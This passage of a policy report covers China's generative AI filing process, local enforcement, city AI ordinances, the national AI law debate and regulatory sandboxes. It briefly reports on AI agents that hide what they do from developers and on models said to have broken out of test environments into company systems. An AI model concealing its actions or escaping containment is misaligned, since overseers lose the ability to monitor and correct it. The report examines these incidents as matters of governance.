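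Filing typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, but varies a lot from case to case. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average there to two months, as GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported. Companies in this market replace their models several times a year, so even two months is a long time.

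The authorities publish no figures on refusals. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may repeat this process for a long time. The closest figure to a success rate is a May 2024 estimate by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that about 45% of the 305 models it counted in China were on file. The others were not necessarily turned down, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 models and may never have wanted to launch them.

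The public list also doesn't show most updates. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, though they are quite different models. In September and October 2026, the CAC reported changes to the details of only one filed service. The standard requires a new assessment after an important update, but the company does this itself. Companies may be telling officials about new versions privately, since Bit Wise's sources described continuing contact after launch. The public can't tell whether anyone outside the company has tested the current version.

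### How local offices differ

The local offices handle very different numbers of cases. In January 2026 Beijing had over 200 filed models, about 30% of the national total, and 147 registered applications, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Bird & Bird put Shanghai's registrations at 145 at the end of 2025. Together the two cities had about two-thirds of the country's registrations. Guangdong, the home of Tencent and Huawei, had only 47 by 20 April 2026, according to an item linked from Yicai's June figures. Guangdong's office might be slower or stricter, or its companies might need registration less often, but the totals alone can't show which.

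The number of generative AI services registered and filed in Shanghai has continued to grow. Cailian Press' *上海：新增5款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported 264 registrations there by 9 November, and Cailian Press' *上海：新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported 213 filings two days later.

Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices tested models themselves, while others said that they only forwarded paperwork to Beijing. Both could be true, since the division of work may vary by province. Experiences also varied over time, and one company's might not match another's from three months earlier.

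Beijing also gives companies one-on-one guidance before they file, which probably saves time on both sides. But the city also does the first review of those filings, and its government advertises its number of filed models as an achievement, so the local office has a reason to help companies pass. The CAC's second review limits the damage if a local office is too lenient with a new model. Local offices also handle registration, but the CAC's announcement mentions no second review for it.

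It is unclear whether what local examiners learn influences the standard. GB/T 45654 lists 41 drafting organisations, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and several national institutes, but no provincial cyberspace office. Examiners' experience could reach TC260 indirectly, because provinces send their cases to the CAC, which guides the committee. The word "registration" in the standard's introduction may reflect that experience, since Article 17 of the interim measures provides only for assessment and filing. No public record connects any of the thresholds to a problem that a local office found.

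Bit Wise quotes a lawyer who said that practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow. If so, the next revision of the standard is where to look for changes to the tests. If it set a minimum score for each risk, or a common set of questions for all companies, that would suggest examiners had noticed the weaknesses of the present tests.

### Enforcement by local offices

Shanghai is the best-documented case. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) describes the city's campaign, which began in late April 2025 as part of a national one. The city's campaign had six targets, including unregistered AI services, unauthorised face and voice cloning, and tools that undress people in photographs. By June, about 2,700 AI agents and more than 820,000 posts had been taken down.

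A second Shanghai campaign that year dealt more directly with filing. MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025) reported in November that the regulator had told app stores to remove 54 apps and had penalised three websites. Bird & Bird adds that the regulator checked whether problems had returned at 26 websites it had earlier ordered to remove AI functions. The three penalised websites had refused to correct their violations, and their penalties were the first that Shanghai imposed under the interim measures, more than two years after the measures took effect. The regulator spared five first-time offenders, whose problems included launching without a safety assessment and offering to ghost-write academic papers. It had them remove the functions and then advised them on how to file.

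Shanghai's office thus mostly tries to bring companies into the system and reserves penalties for those that refuse. This is probably sensible when many small companies may not know the rules, but it also means that a company risks little by launching first and filing later if it cooperates once caught.

Regulators in Chongqing also penalised four AI providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*.

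In 2026 Shanghai's efforts again centred on content. From late June, the city's cyberspace office targeted seven problems, including "digital slop", false information, impersonation, harm to minors and unlawful AI services. The news outlet Jiemian reported that by 28 July platforms in the city had removed more than 1.74 million items and acted against over 4,200 accounts. The Shanghai Cyberspace Administration's *亮剑浦江丨一图读懂“亮剑浦江·2026” 聚焦两大领域七项重点* (2026) had announced another round of inspections with other departments on 22 July.

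Most of these figures count posts and accounts, so they show plenty of activity but are a poor measure of how well companies follow GB/T 45654. None of the reports describes a filed service that lost its filing number because its share of acceptable answers fell below 90%, or a company that officials caught training on data it had no right to use.

CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter clauses, and the reference tests suggest which would be hardest to enforce. To check whether a company had consent to use the personal information in its training data, an examiner would need the data, the records and a lot of time. The weekly keyword updates and the repeat assessments after a new version take place after filing, when the company has less reason to be thorough.

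The labelling rules are a useful comparison because anyone can see whether a picture has a label. They took effect in September 2025. Bird & Bird reports that by 25 November the CAC had summoned the operators of a batch of apps with missing or faulty labels, ordered corrections and had some of the apps taken down.

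## How cities and provinces write their own AI ordinances

Cities and provinces examine models under national rules, and they can also write AI rules of their own. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first AI ordinances in 2022, and eight more places worked on one in 2026. All of these ordinances are meant to promote the AI industry, with some articles on safety. State media and some of the officials involved present them as groundwork for a national AI law, so they are a good place to look for safety requirements that began locally.

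### Shenzhen and Shanghai in 2022

Shenzhen adopted China's first AI ordinance on 30 August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) have 73 articles, only ten of which are in the chapter on governance. Most of the others cover matters such as research funding, computing power, public data, land and recruitment.

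Article 66 sorts AI applications by risk. High-risk applications need an assessment and a risk warning in advance. For low- and medium-risk applications, companies disclose information in advance and the authorities monitor them afterwards. Shanghai chose nearly the same model three weeks later. Article 65 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022) places high-risk products on a list and requires a compliance review, while other products need only disclosure and later control.

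Neither ordinance defines "high-risk". Both leave the details to separate measures by the city government, so a developer can't tell from either text whether its product needs an assessment.

Shenzhen requires companies to explain in plain terms any algorithms used in public decision-making or in commercial fields that involve the public interest, whereas Shanghai only encourages such explanations. Shenzhen's ethics committee is supposed to supervise how companies follow ethical norms, while Shanghai's mainly gives expert advice. Shanghai bars employers from setting discriminatory conditions when they use AI in hiring and promotion. It also lets city departments list minor violations that they will not punish.

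Shenzhen's AI ordinance bans products that endanger national security, discriminate against users or charge them different prices based on their habits. It sets no penalties of its own for violations and refers to the Civil Code and other national laws, although Shenzhen could have gone further as a special economic zone.

The ordinance, China's first, was also partly national in origin. According to the official explanation published with it, the Party's central leadership and the State Council told Shenzhen in October 2020 to take the lead in exploring AI and several other new fields. The drafters based their definition of AI on a State Council plan and consulted a provincial plan and a TC260 practice guide on AI ethics. This process is close to Heilmann's model, except that a national committee had already supplied some of the material.

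Liaowang reports that Shenzhen's legislature inspected how the city's ordinance was working and found that departments were better at publishing scenarios (real-world settings opened to AI products) than at getting the products into use. The city then took up the legislature's advice in later policies. A policy experiment should produce this kind of learning, but in this case it concerned the spread of AI rather than its safety.

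### Where the 2026 ordinances stand

Few places followed in the next three years. Hangzhou passed an ordinance on robots in December 2025. China Daily's *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou* described it as a framework for research, pilot testing and data access. In 2026, two provinces and six cities acted at almost the same time. All eight are on the prosperous coast, in Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Fujian and Guangdong.

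| Place | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| Suzhou | In force since 1 December 2026 |
| Jiangsu province | Standing committee sent the draft to the full provincial congress on 2 December |
| Guangzhou | Third review and vote planned for October; outcome unclear |
| Nanjing | First review in June; second review pending in October |
| Wuxi | First review complete; second review pending in October |
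| Xiamen | Public comment in July and August; second review pending in October |
| Hangzhou | Public comment in July and August; first review pending in October |
| Guangdong province | Public comment in September; first review pending in October |

Suzhou's legislature passed its AI ordinance on 1 September and the province approved it on 30 September, according to Xinhua Daily's *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规出台* (2026), although Liaowang still counted it among the drafts in mid-October. Nanjing may also be further along than the table shows. At the end of November, the provincial standing committee received 18 regulations from Nanjing and other cities for approval, according to Xinhua Daily's *省十四届人大常委会第二十六次会议开幕* (2026), which did not name the regulations.

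Jiangsu's AI ordinance began in the provincial congress, where two groups of ten deputies each filed a motion for one. A committee merged the motions and agreed that an ordinance was needed, the Nanjing newspaper 扬子晚报 (2026) reported in May. The legislature made it a priority for the year, and the provincial industry department presented a draft in July. Residents could comment until 31 October. The full congress is due to vote in early 2027, according to the timetable in 扬子晚报's *事关江苏人工智能产业发展，省人大常委会征集意见建议* (2026).

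The timing casts doubt on the idea that each level learns from trials at the level below. Suzhou's ordinance had been in force for one day when Jiangsu's standing committee voted to send the provincial draft to the full congress. Nanjing and Wuxi, also in Jiangsu, were drafting their own rules at the same time. The province could borrow wording from its cities but had no time to see how any of their rules worked in practice.

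Industry and planning departments have leading roles in this work, while the CAC leads on most national AI rules. The head of Jiangsu's industry department explained the provincial draft to legislators, and Guangzhou's planning department is to implement the city's ordinance. In Nanjing, advisers on the draft included the chairman of a technology company and the managers of an innovation district. Nanjing Daily's *南京立法护航AI“一人公司”创新创业* (2026) reported that the drafters accepted most suggestions. One deputy, an executive at an engineering company, wanted a city committee to review the ethics of major public projects before they start, but the newspaper did not say whether the drafters accepted this proposal.

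The provisions that cities and provinces advertise as firsts are mostly about business. Suzhou's ordinance is the first in China to support "one-person companies", businesses that a single founder runs with the help of AI. Jiangsu's draft is the province's first to mention tokens, the units of text or other data in which AI companies measure and bill for a model's work. Xinhua Daily's *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026) reports that a review of the draft by a committee of the Jiangsu legislature produced suggestions for cheaper computing power, common data formats and wider use of AI in government and industry.

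### Which safety clauses are new

Safety still has a larger place than it did in 2022. 扬子晚报's *《南京市人工智能产业发展和创新应用促进条例（草案）》进入审议* (2026) lists safety governance as one of seven chapters in Nanjing's draft, and the Suzhou and Xiamen texts also cover it. Liaowang's comparison of the drafts, together with reports on Guangzhou's, gives enough detail to compare the main clauses with the national rules.

| Clause | Where | Who must act | Relation to national rules |
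|---|---|---|---|
| Model assessment, filing, ethics review and labels | Across the 2026 drafts | AI companies | Repeats them |
| Preventing illegal content, reviewing content, emergency response | Jiangsu, Wuxi, Hangzhou | Providers of generative AI | Repeats them |
| Explaining algorithmic decisions on request | Jiangsu | AI service providers | Adds detail |
| Assessing algorithms for fairness and explainability | Hangzhou | Algorithm providers | Adds detail |
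| Safety intervention in self-driving and medical AI | Guangzhou | Those who research or apply AI | Probably new as a general duty |
| Monitoring the effect of AI on jobs | Nanjing, Hangzhou | Labour departments | New as a legal duty |
| Disclosing and recording how algorithms inform public decisions | Hangzhou | Public bodies | Largely new |
| Open-source incentives and compliance | Hangzhou | Mainly the city government | New, but mostly promotion |

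The first two rows list the duties that matter most to a chatbot developer, and companies already have those duties under national measures. Repeating them in an ordinance may help local officials who want everything in one place, but it adds no new duties for the developer.

Jiangsu's clause on explanation is more substantial. It covers algorithmic decisions in public administration, health care, finance and justice that may affect a person's rights or the public interest. Someone whose rights are at stake can ask the AI provider for an easy-to-understand explanation, and the provider is legally responsible for giving one. Shenzhen's 2022 clause required an explanation to the general public, which is less useful to a person whose loan application was rejected.

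The national Personal Information Protection Law already lets people ask for an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects their rights. Jiangsu's draft usefully adds to this right by naming the fields where the duty to explain applies and placing that duty on the AI provider, which may not be the bank or hospital that made the decision. Liaowang presents the draft's requirement as a response to a problem that existing rules do not yet cover in detail.

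The magazine also links explainability to keeping AI under human control, and mentions recent reports of agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training. A patient's right to an explanation has little to do with that problem. A company could properly describe a system's "basic principles and limitations" to users, as Hangzhou's draft requires, while an agent running on that system hides what it is doing from its developer.

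Guangzhou's draft deals more directly with physical safety. It would ban the use of AI in self-driving, medical assistance and similar settings without an effective mechanism for safety intervention, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *广州拟为人工智能立法* (2026). The newspaper's summary does not specify what counts as effective, so the clause might allow safeguards as different as a human driver who can take the wheel and software that stops the car. The draft would also set up a centre to help the city's companies with filing and testing under the national procedure.

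The clauses on jobs address a concern that barely featured in the national safety rules. Nanjing and Hangzhou would have their labour departments monitor how AI affects employment. Hangzhou's draft also aims to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs or for avoiding their duties to workers, and calls for retraining and help with finding new work. Shenzhen's ordinance had already called for research on employment, and the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 called for assessments of the risk to jobs. The cities' modest contribution would be to turn a central policy aim into a legal duty for a named department.

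Hangzhou's draft goes furthest on the government's own use of AI. When officials use an algorithm to help make a public decision, the draft would require them to publish the algorithm's basic logic and main parameters and keep a reviewable record of the whole process. Hangzhou can try this without waiting for Beijing because the requirement applies to its own departments.

Hangzhou's draft also has a chapter on open source, meaning software or models that anyone can download and adapt. It offers incentives for open-source work and covers legal compliance and international exchange. Dong Yulan, an official at the city's planning department, told Liaowang that the field lacks clear legal rules, so localities should gain experience first. As Liaowang describes it, the chapter doesn't address what happens when someone removes the safeguards from an open model, which is the main safety concern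 about releasing one.

The new drafts keep the Shenzhen and Shanghai model of graded supervision, with grades based mainly on the risk of a particular application. Dong said the level of supervision should depend on the scenario, the degree of intelligence and a prior risk assessment, and should be adjustable. Nanjing and Hangzhou would also allow limited trials of new products whose risks are uncertain. However, four years after Shenzhen's ordinance, the drafts still leave the detailed risk lists for later.

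### Consensus or copying?

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, sees the similarity of the drafts as a sign that localities have reached a degree of consensus, which national legislators can use. But much of the similarity seems to come from copying, which makes it weaker evidence than if several cities had tried different rules and settled on the same one.

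Jiangsu said that it had no national AI law to follow and had drawn on Shanghai and Shenzhen when it defined the AI industry. Its officials also reused Shenzhen's reasons. In its 2022 explanation, Shenzhen argued that it should consider both the emerging global system of AI governance and its own situation, regulate the industry in an orderly way through local legislation, and create a model of governance with many participants. In July 2026 the head of Jiangsu's industry department made the same argument to legislators in almost the same words, replacing the special economic zone with the province.

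Copying is an efficient way to draft a law, and Jiangsu may have studied Shenzhen's experience before it borrowed the text. But national legislators can learn much less from eight drafts with a common source than from eight written independently. Ang's directed improvisation depends on variety, and most of the safety clauses vary too little to provide it, though those on explanation, jobs and public decisions come closer.

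### What cities cannot decide

The people Liaowang interviewed agreed that some questions need national legislation, including who is liable for harm, what rights citizens have, how to govern AI across regions and what China should seek in international rules. They wanted national law to establish that AI has no legal personality and that people bear responsibility for what it does. They also wanted the law to divide that responsibility among the company providing a service, the organisation deploying it and the person using it. They asked for national rules on intellectual property in training data and AI output as well.

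National law limits what local AI ordinances can cover. The Legislation Law reserves the basic civil system, along with crimes and punishments, for national laws. A city can require a hospital to keep records of how it uses a diagnostic model, but it can't create new negligence rules for patients harmed by the model. The law further limits ordinary cities to urban and rural development, environmental protection, cultural heritage and grassroots governance. AI is not on that list, which may help explain why their ordinances concentrate on industrial parks, public data and services that cities already run.

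City rules also face a practical problem because chatbots serve the whole country. If Suzhou alone made a company liable for every harmful answer, the company could move. Cities have the most freedom with AI that stays in one place, such as a self-driving taxi or a tool in a government office, which is where the Guangzhou and Hangzhou drafts add something.

### The dispute over a national AI law

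The local ordinances may prepare the way for a national AI law, but legal scholars disagree about whether China should pass one. Three groups have written drafts. In the first two, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, proposed a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a permit, and a group at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) proposed heavier duties for "critical AI".

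The third group, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page "AI Basic Law 1.0" in April 2026. AI Safety in China describes it as a statement of principles that leaves the details to later rules. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier argued for four laws in parallel: a basic law and separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector. The draft nevertheless has some firm content:

- It prohibits uses such as manipulating minors, large-scale unlawful surveillance and serious violations of dignity.
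- It treats AI as high-risk in fields that include courts, government enforcement, education, employment, finance and health care.
- It gives developers, providers, deployers and users different duties, which is the division that the people Liaowang interviewed wanted.
- It grants rights to people affected by AI and limits how the state may use it.

Several of the high-risk fields also appear in Jiangsu's clause on explanation, although nothing shows that either group of drafters borrowed from the other.

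Zhou Hui, who led the CASS draft, has made the most forceful case for a comprehensive law. In an essay that AI Safety in China summarised in late 2025, Zhou argued that the current mix of principles, sector rules and low-ranking regulations is poorly coordinated and weakly implemented. Zhou opposed developing AI first and regulating it later, because AI's risks spread through the whole system. A comprehensive law would cover an AI system from design to retirement and restrain the companies and public bodies that gain power from it. Zhou also wanted the State Council to be able to suspend the development or use of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions. No city could exercise that power over a national company, and a ministry would struggle to find a basis for it in existing law.

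The two state-media articles of April 2026 took the other side, calling conditions for a unified law "not ripe". A Fudan University centre took a similar position in May. The university's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) calls for "moving fast in small steps", arguing that the broader effects of a new technology may take about ten years to become visible.

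Small steps suit problems that regulators can correct later, such as those with AI companions, but not the irreversible harm that Zhou had in mind. A short basic law could partly address both concerns by defining responsibilities and emergency powers while leaving technical thresholds to ministries and TC260. It would settle little, though, if it also left the emergency powers to later rules.

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but the national legislature's later plans were vaguer, and by late 2025 a comprehensive law no longer seemed urgent. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan revived it. On 31 July, the day after a meeting of the Party's Politburo called for better AI governance, the state planning agency said it would accelerate work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree. None of the official statements in 2026 gives a date or specifies whether the law would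 be a short statement of principles or a detailed code.

What happens to the local ordinances will largely depend on whether national legislators choose a short basic law or a detailed code. A basic law would leave most of them in place and give cities a national text to implement. A detailed code would override local clauses that contradict it. Jiangsu's rule on explanation and Hangzhou's on public decisions would then remain in force only if they were compatible with the code or if national legislators had adopted them.

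## What regulatory sandboxes and trial zones test and report

Chinese cities also run trials in which companies use new AI products under supervision. If local experience shapes national safety rules, the effect should be easiest to see in these trials, because officials can learn what goes wrong before a rule covers the whole country. *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists three uses for such trials: finding risks early, helping regulators learn, and refining requirements before they apply at scale.

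### Four arrangements that people call pilots

| Arrangement | What the authorities provide | Example | Main question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | Permission to operate before normal approval | Robot performers in Yizhuang, Beijing | Can this product run safely within set limits? |
| Data sandbox | Controlled access to data that may not circulate freely | Shared medical data in Beijing (a near example) | Can companies train on the data without exposing it? |
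| National trial zone | A ministry's designation, with tasks attached | MIIT's AI pilot zones | How should localities carry out a national policy? |
| Scenario testing ground | Roads, sites, data or a first customer | Self-driving cars in Yizhuang and Wuhan | Does the technology work outside the laboratory? |

In *China's Scenario-based Innovation*, Stokols (2026) distinguishes sandboxes from scenarios by what the state does. In a sandbox, the state agrees not to enforce certain rules within a bounded space. Britain's financial regulator, which proposed the first sandbox in 2015, used purely legal tools such as waivers and restricted authorisations. In a scenario (场景), the state supplies things like a stretch of road, data from several departments, or a city government willing to be the first buyer. In 2022, six central agencies told localities to publish lists of scenarios regularly, so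 that support for AI would move from "giving policies" and "giving projects" to "giving opportunities".

A humanoid robot centre in western Beijing is a typical scenario. More than 100 robots practise assembling parts, making beds and picking tomatoes there. According to the Shijingshan District government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025), the district contributed the venue, funding and help with scenarios. The district did not set up the centre to test a rule, though the centre may well make the robots safer.

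Data sandboxes are harder to identify. In one, a company would train its model on data such as hospital records inside an environment that the data never leave. Beijing's national test base for medical AI comes close. According to the Beijing Municipal Health Commission's *From Laying a Solid Foundation to Empowerment and Efficiency Enhancement* (2026), the city has built shared platforms there for computing power, data and models, and is trying to resolve disputes over data rights and intellectual property that had held back cooperation between hospitals and companies. The city also pays up to ¥500,000 to a company that opens a training dataset to the public for the first time through an approved base. The city's application guide, *数据“首开放”奖励申报说明*, bases the award on the dataset's size, quality, update frequency and results. A company could do well on all four without anyone checking whether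 a model trained on the data leaks personal information.

The English word "pilot" is used for both *shidian* (试点), a policy pilot, and *zhongshi* (中试), an engineering term for the stage between a laboratory prototype and industrial production. The medical base is a *zhongshi* base. Huanqiu's *2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026) reported that Henan is building *zhongshi* bases for medicine and agriculture. Counting them as policy experiments would greatly overstate how many rules China is trying out.

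### How Yizhuang admits virtual idols and robots

The best-documented AI sandbox is in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial zone usually called Yizhuang. Commercial performances in China need a licence, and robots and digital characters had no way to get one. In June 2026 the zone issued a trial plan for "sandbox approval" and gave its first certificate to Yuri, an AI virtual idol with more than a million followers. In August it admitted three companies with robots that dance, play instruments or interact with an audience.

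Beijing Daily's *为虚拟偶像核发全国首张“数字艺人卡”* (2026) and Science and Technology Daily's *北京经开区“沙盒审批”助力新兴产业合规发展* (2026) describe the procedure:

1. **Application.** A business under the zone's authority can apply if no rule covers its product or the product departs from current norms. Officials look at the company's credit record, its intellectual property, the stability of the technology and its ability to control risks. A digital performer also needs proof of identity and ownership, and must pass a content safety review of the model.
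2. **Review.** Officials and experts from the industry judge whether the project is lawful, controllable, suited to the industry and new.
3. **Trial plan.** The company writes a plan and can start once reviewers approve it.
4. **Trial.** A safety officer supervises every performance. The company keeps data and reports in real time, and officials check for risks at set points.
5. **Termination.** Officials stop the trial if they find a major safety hazard or if it cannot achieve the expected results.
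6. **Exit.** A company that has finished its trial as planned, with no accidents and no compliance disputes, can apply to leave the sandbox. Several departments check the case together and then issue an ordinary performance licence.

Beijing Youth Daily's *数字艺人获颁“沙盒审批”证明* (2026) defines sandbox approval as a simpler procedure with some rules temporarily relaxed, within limits on area, time and number of users. The main relaxation for the performers is that they can go on stage before they hold the formal licence, and the zone treats them as members of the cast. Their safety duties increased. One robot company said it did not see entry as a lowering of requirements, since it now had to take fuller responsibility for safety and operations. The owner of the virtual idol said that companies fear not knowing where the rules are more than the rules themselves. Both companies had just received certificates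 and so had good reason to speak well of the scheme, but the point about certainty is believable.

The monitoring is intensive. According to the zone's own account, *全国首个具身机器人演出“沙盒审批”试点落地北京经开区* (2026), officials can follow each robot's location, live video and operating data, and the system raises an alert when something looks wrong. The system also links each robot to a company and to named safety officers. At the launch it covered three companies, seven robots, 14 safety officers and 16 cameras. Keeping two safety officers per robot would be very expensive with seven thousand robots. If the trial goes well, part of the reason may be staffing that nobody will repeat elsewhere, which is the problem Wang and Yang found in Chinese pilots generally.

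### What an accident-free trial can show

Yizhuang has grounds for failing a trial, which the interim measures on generative AI do not appear to have. This is some evidence against the expectation that AI sandboxes would lack a pass mark. But the company drafts the plan that officials judge it against, and the zone has not published the targets.

The requirement of no accidents is clear, but it is a weak test unless the trial is long. Suppose each performance has the same chance *p* of an accident, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* performances without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest accident rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, which is roughly 3/n:

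| Performances without an accident | Accident rate still compatible with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | Up to about 1 in 7 |
| 100 | Up to about 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | Up to about 1 in 334 |
| 3,000 | Up to about 1 in 1,000 |

A robot band that plays 100 concerts without hurting anyone could still injure someone about once every 34 concerts. Officials would learn much more from near misses than from the absence of accidents, and Yizhuang's system probably records some of them, such as when a robot stops unexpectedly or a safety officer steps in. Whether anyone outside the zone learns from the trial depends on what happens to those records.

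The zone has published few details of these arrangements. Its approval bureau monitors the live data and takes part in the scheme's expansion. The bureau plans to extend sandbox approval to robots in industry, commercial services and public administration, and to turn "mature experience" into permanent arrangements. The zone's announcement contains no mention of reporting to the CAC, MIIT or TC260, or of any plan to publish what went wrong.

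Chinese legal scholars Luo Zhimin and Hong Yifan (2026) propose a stricter sandbox for generative AI in *生成式AI监管沙盒的构建*. They would define exemptions by time, setting and type of user, and require disclosure throughout the trial. At the end, the company would have to deal properly with the data it had collected and write an exit report with the regulator. If TC260 received these reports, its standards writers could compare results across cities.

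Yizhuang also has an interest in the outcome. It recruits companies, admits them to the sandbox and leads the assessment of whether they succeeded. The zone had nurtured the first company to enter and had already made Yuri a "digital resident". A national regulator with no stake in the zone's industry would be a more convincing judge, though it would probably know less about robots on stage.

### Automatic entry in Guangzhou

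Guangzhou's sandbox has almost the opposite design to Yizhuang's. The Economic Daily commentary *打破AI沙盒监管的区域壁垒* (Yang Jinhui, 2026) compares the two. One-person companies enter Guangzhou's sandbox automatically and usually stay for a year. During that time, officials make no on-site inspections except to follow up complaints or leads, or as part of a special campaign. They do not punish a first violation.

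Guangzhou's scheme tests little, because nobody selects the products or approves a trial plan, so there is no stated result that a company could fail to reach. It is closer to a grace period for small businesses, and it may be a good one, since a founder working alone can hardly deal with frequent inspections. But officials who stay away unless someone complains will mostly learn about harms that users notice, such as a rude chatbot, rather than harms users can't see, such as a company training its chatbot on stolen medical records.

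Yang complains that the market is divided because every place has its own rules for entry, operation and exit. A model that has passed in one province may have to start again in the next. Some localities have agreed to recognise each other's results, but only through separate deals. Yang wants national baseline rules, more detailed rules for each field, and exit certificates valid throughout the country.

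If a certificate from any city were recognized nationwide, companies would have reason to apply wherever the test was easiest, and cities competing for AI companies would have reason to make it easy. The baseline rules would therefore have to come before national recognition. So far, the national documents offer only a general direction. The current five-year plan calls for exploring "sandbox supervision", and the measures on AI companions endorse tolerant, graded regulation. Sandbox design is unsettled abroad too. Lü Yue, Chen Xu and colleagues (2026), in *静态到敏捷*, compared AI sandboxes in nine countries and found that they differed on basics such as their legal authority and how far regulators may go.

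### Trials that follow a national rule

MIIT's trial of ethics review is closer to AI safety than anything in Yizhuang or Guangzhou. MIIT and nine other departments issued the trial measures in March 2026. According to Yicai, MIIT started a programme on 9 May asking the provinces with its national AI pilot zones to explore how to put the review into practice.

The rule therefore came two months before the trial. The reviews are already required, and the provinces are to find out how to organise them and who should take part. This resembles the nationwide coordinated work that Tsai and Lin described. The measures are provisional, and the provinces' reports could still change the requirements. A later version that dropped a step provinces found unworkable, or added one that some of them invented, would be good evidence of learning from a trial, but six months is too short for such evidence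 to appear.

Chengdu is testing its measures to promote the AI industry, which took effect on 1 September 2026 and are the first AI rule in China issued by a city government rather than a local congress. A city official told Science and Technology Daily for *全国首个人工智能地方政府规章《成都市促进人工智能产业发展办法》正式实施* (2026) that this form was easier to amend. The official described a sequence in which a rule is issued, tested in practice and then turned into an ordinance, and cited the Legislation Law's two-year provision on local government rules. The newspaper presents the ordinance as optional, but the provision may force Chengdu to review some of its measures by September 2028. Any such review would mostly cover industrial policy, since the 36 articles deal largely with research, computing power, data, talent and the use of AI in factories, schools and hospitals.

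### Sandboxes in the local drafts and TC260's framework

The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts would allow trials "within a limited scope" for technologies and business models that are highly innovative but whose risks are still uncertain. According to Liaowang, the clauses would write existing local practice into law. That would help officials who fear blame for approving something that later fails. It would help developers of public chatbots less, because a city would have a weak legal basis for using its ordinance to excuse a company from national filing.

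TC260 also supports sandboxes, and section 4.3 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* covers "establishing a flexible, dynamic, and controllable AI regulatory sandbox mechanism". According to the framework's opening principle, sandboxes should give new technologies room to make and correct errors, while the authorities act promptly against risks to the public, national security and human survival. An official at a cyberspace research institute used nearly the same words about room for error in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻.

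No city has to act on this. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed for 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said the framework is guidance but that regulators can still assess companies against it. It could also be useful for sandboxes, since it would give cities a common list of risks to test for.

Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computing environment that a program should not be able to leave, and Chinese discussions sometimes switch between the two meanings. Yang's commentary starts with models from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of their tests and entered real companies' systems, and then turns to the shortcomings of China's regulatory sandboxes. But those incidents were failures of isolation, which a certificate from a development zone would not have prevented. A CAICT standard that Yang mentions does address isolation. It uses six criteria to assess the environments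 in which AI agents run, including how well they contain an agent and control its permissions. It is an industry standard, and Yang wants a national one that sets minimum security settings.

### What self-driving cars did differently

Self-driving cars are the closest thing in Chinese AI to a local trial that went national. Beijing's transport authorities issued trial rules for tests on public roads in December 2017, and Shanghai followed in early 2018. That April, MIIT and the ministries of public security and transport issued trial rules for the whole country. The centre followed the cities, as in Heilmann's account. But four months was too short to learn much from the tests, so the national rule-makers more likely drew on the text of the cities' rules than on their test results.

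Yizhuang's testing zone for self-driving cars started work about two years after the first national rules, and by Stokols's account it has recorded rare and awkward situations on public streets for some five years. Companies there and in Wuhan had legal and political protection while their cars encountered delivery tricycles and unpredictable pedestrians that simulators don't reproduce. Stokols presents this as help for the companies' technology, but it could also inform safety rules, since it gives regulators a long record of what goes wrong.

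Cars suit local trials for reasons that mostly don't apply to chatbots. A city controls its roads and can keep a test car on certain streets. Police already investigate crashes, and distance driven provides a common measure of exposure. People usually see when a car fails, whereas a language model can give a few users dangerous advice in private. Robot failures are also easy to see. Most of the 21 humanoids in Yizhuang's half marathon in April 2025 did not finish, and several fell over at the start in front of the press.

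A faster example of local technology going national is Hangzhou's health code, the phone app used to decide who could move around during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Stokols, Hangzhou tried it out in early 2020 and the whole country had it within weeks. So Beijing can adopt a local idea quickly when it wants to, but here it adopted a tool for controlling the public, before anyone could have evaluated the trial.

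### Looking for a pilot behind each national requirement

The table sets the main national requirements discussed so far against their earliest documented sources.

| National requirement | Earliest documented source | Part played by a local trial |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment before launch | CAC rules on online news and on services that sway opinion, 2017–2018 | None documented |
| Method for labelling AI-made content | TC260 practice guide, 2023 | None documented |
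| Test questions and pass marks for generative AI | TC260 documents | None documented |
| Graded supervision by risk | Earlier national rules on data and algorithms; Shenzhen's AI ordinance, 2022 | A possible model in Shenzhen's text, but no trial results |
| Ethics review | Joint trial measures, March 2026 | Trial began two months after the rule |
| Conditions for road tests of self-driving cars | Beijing's trial rules, December 2017 | City rules came first; influence likely |

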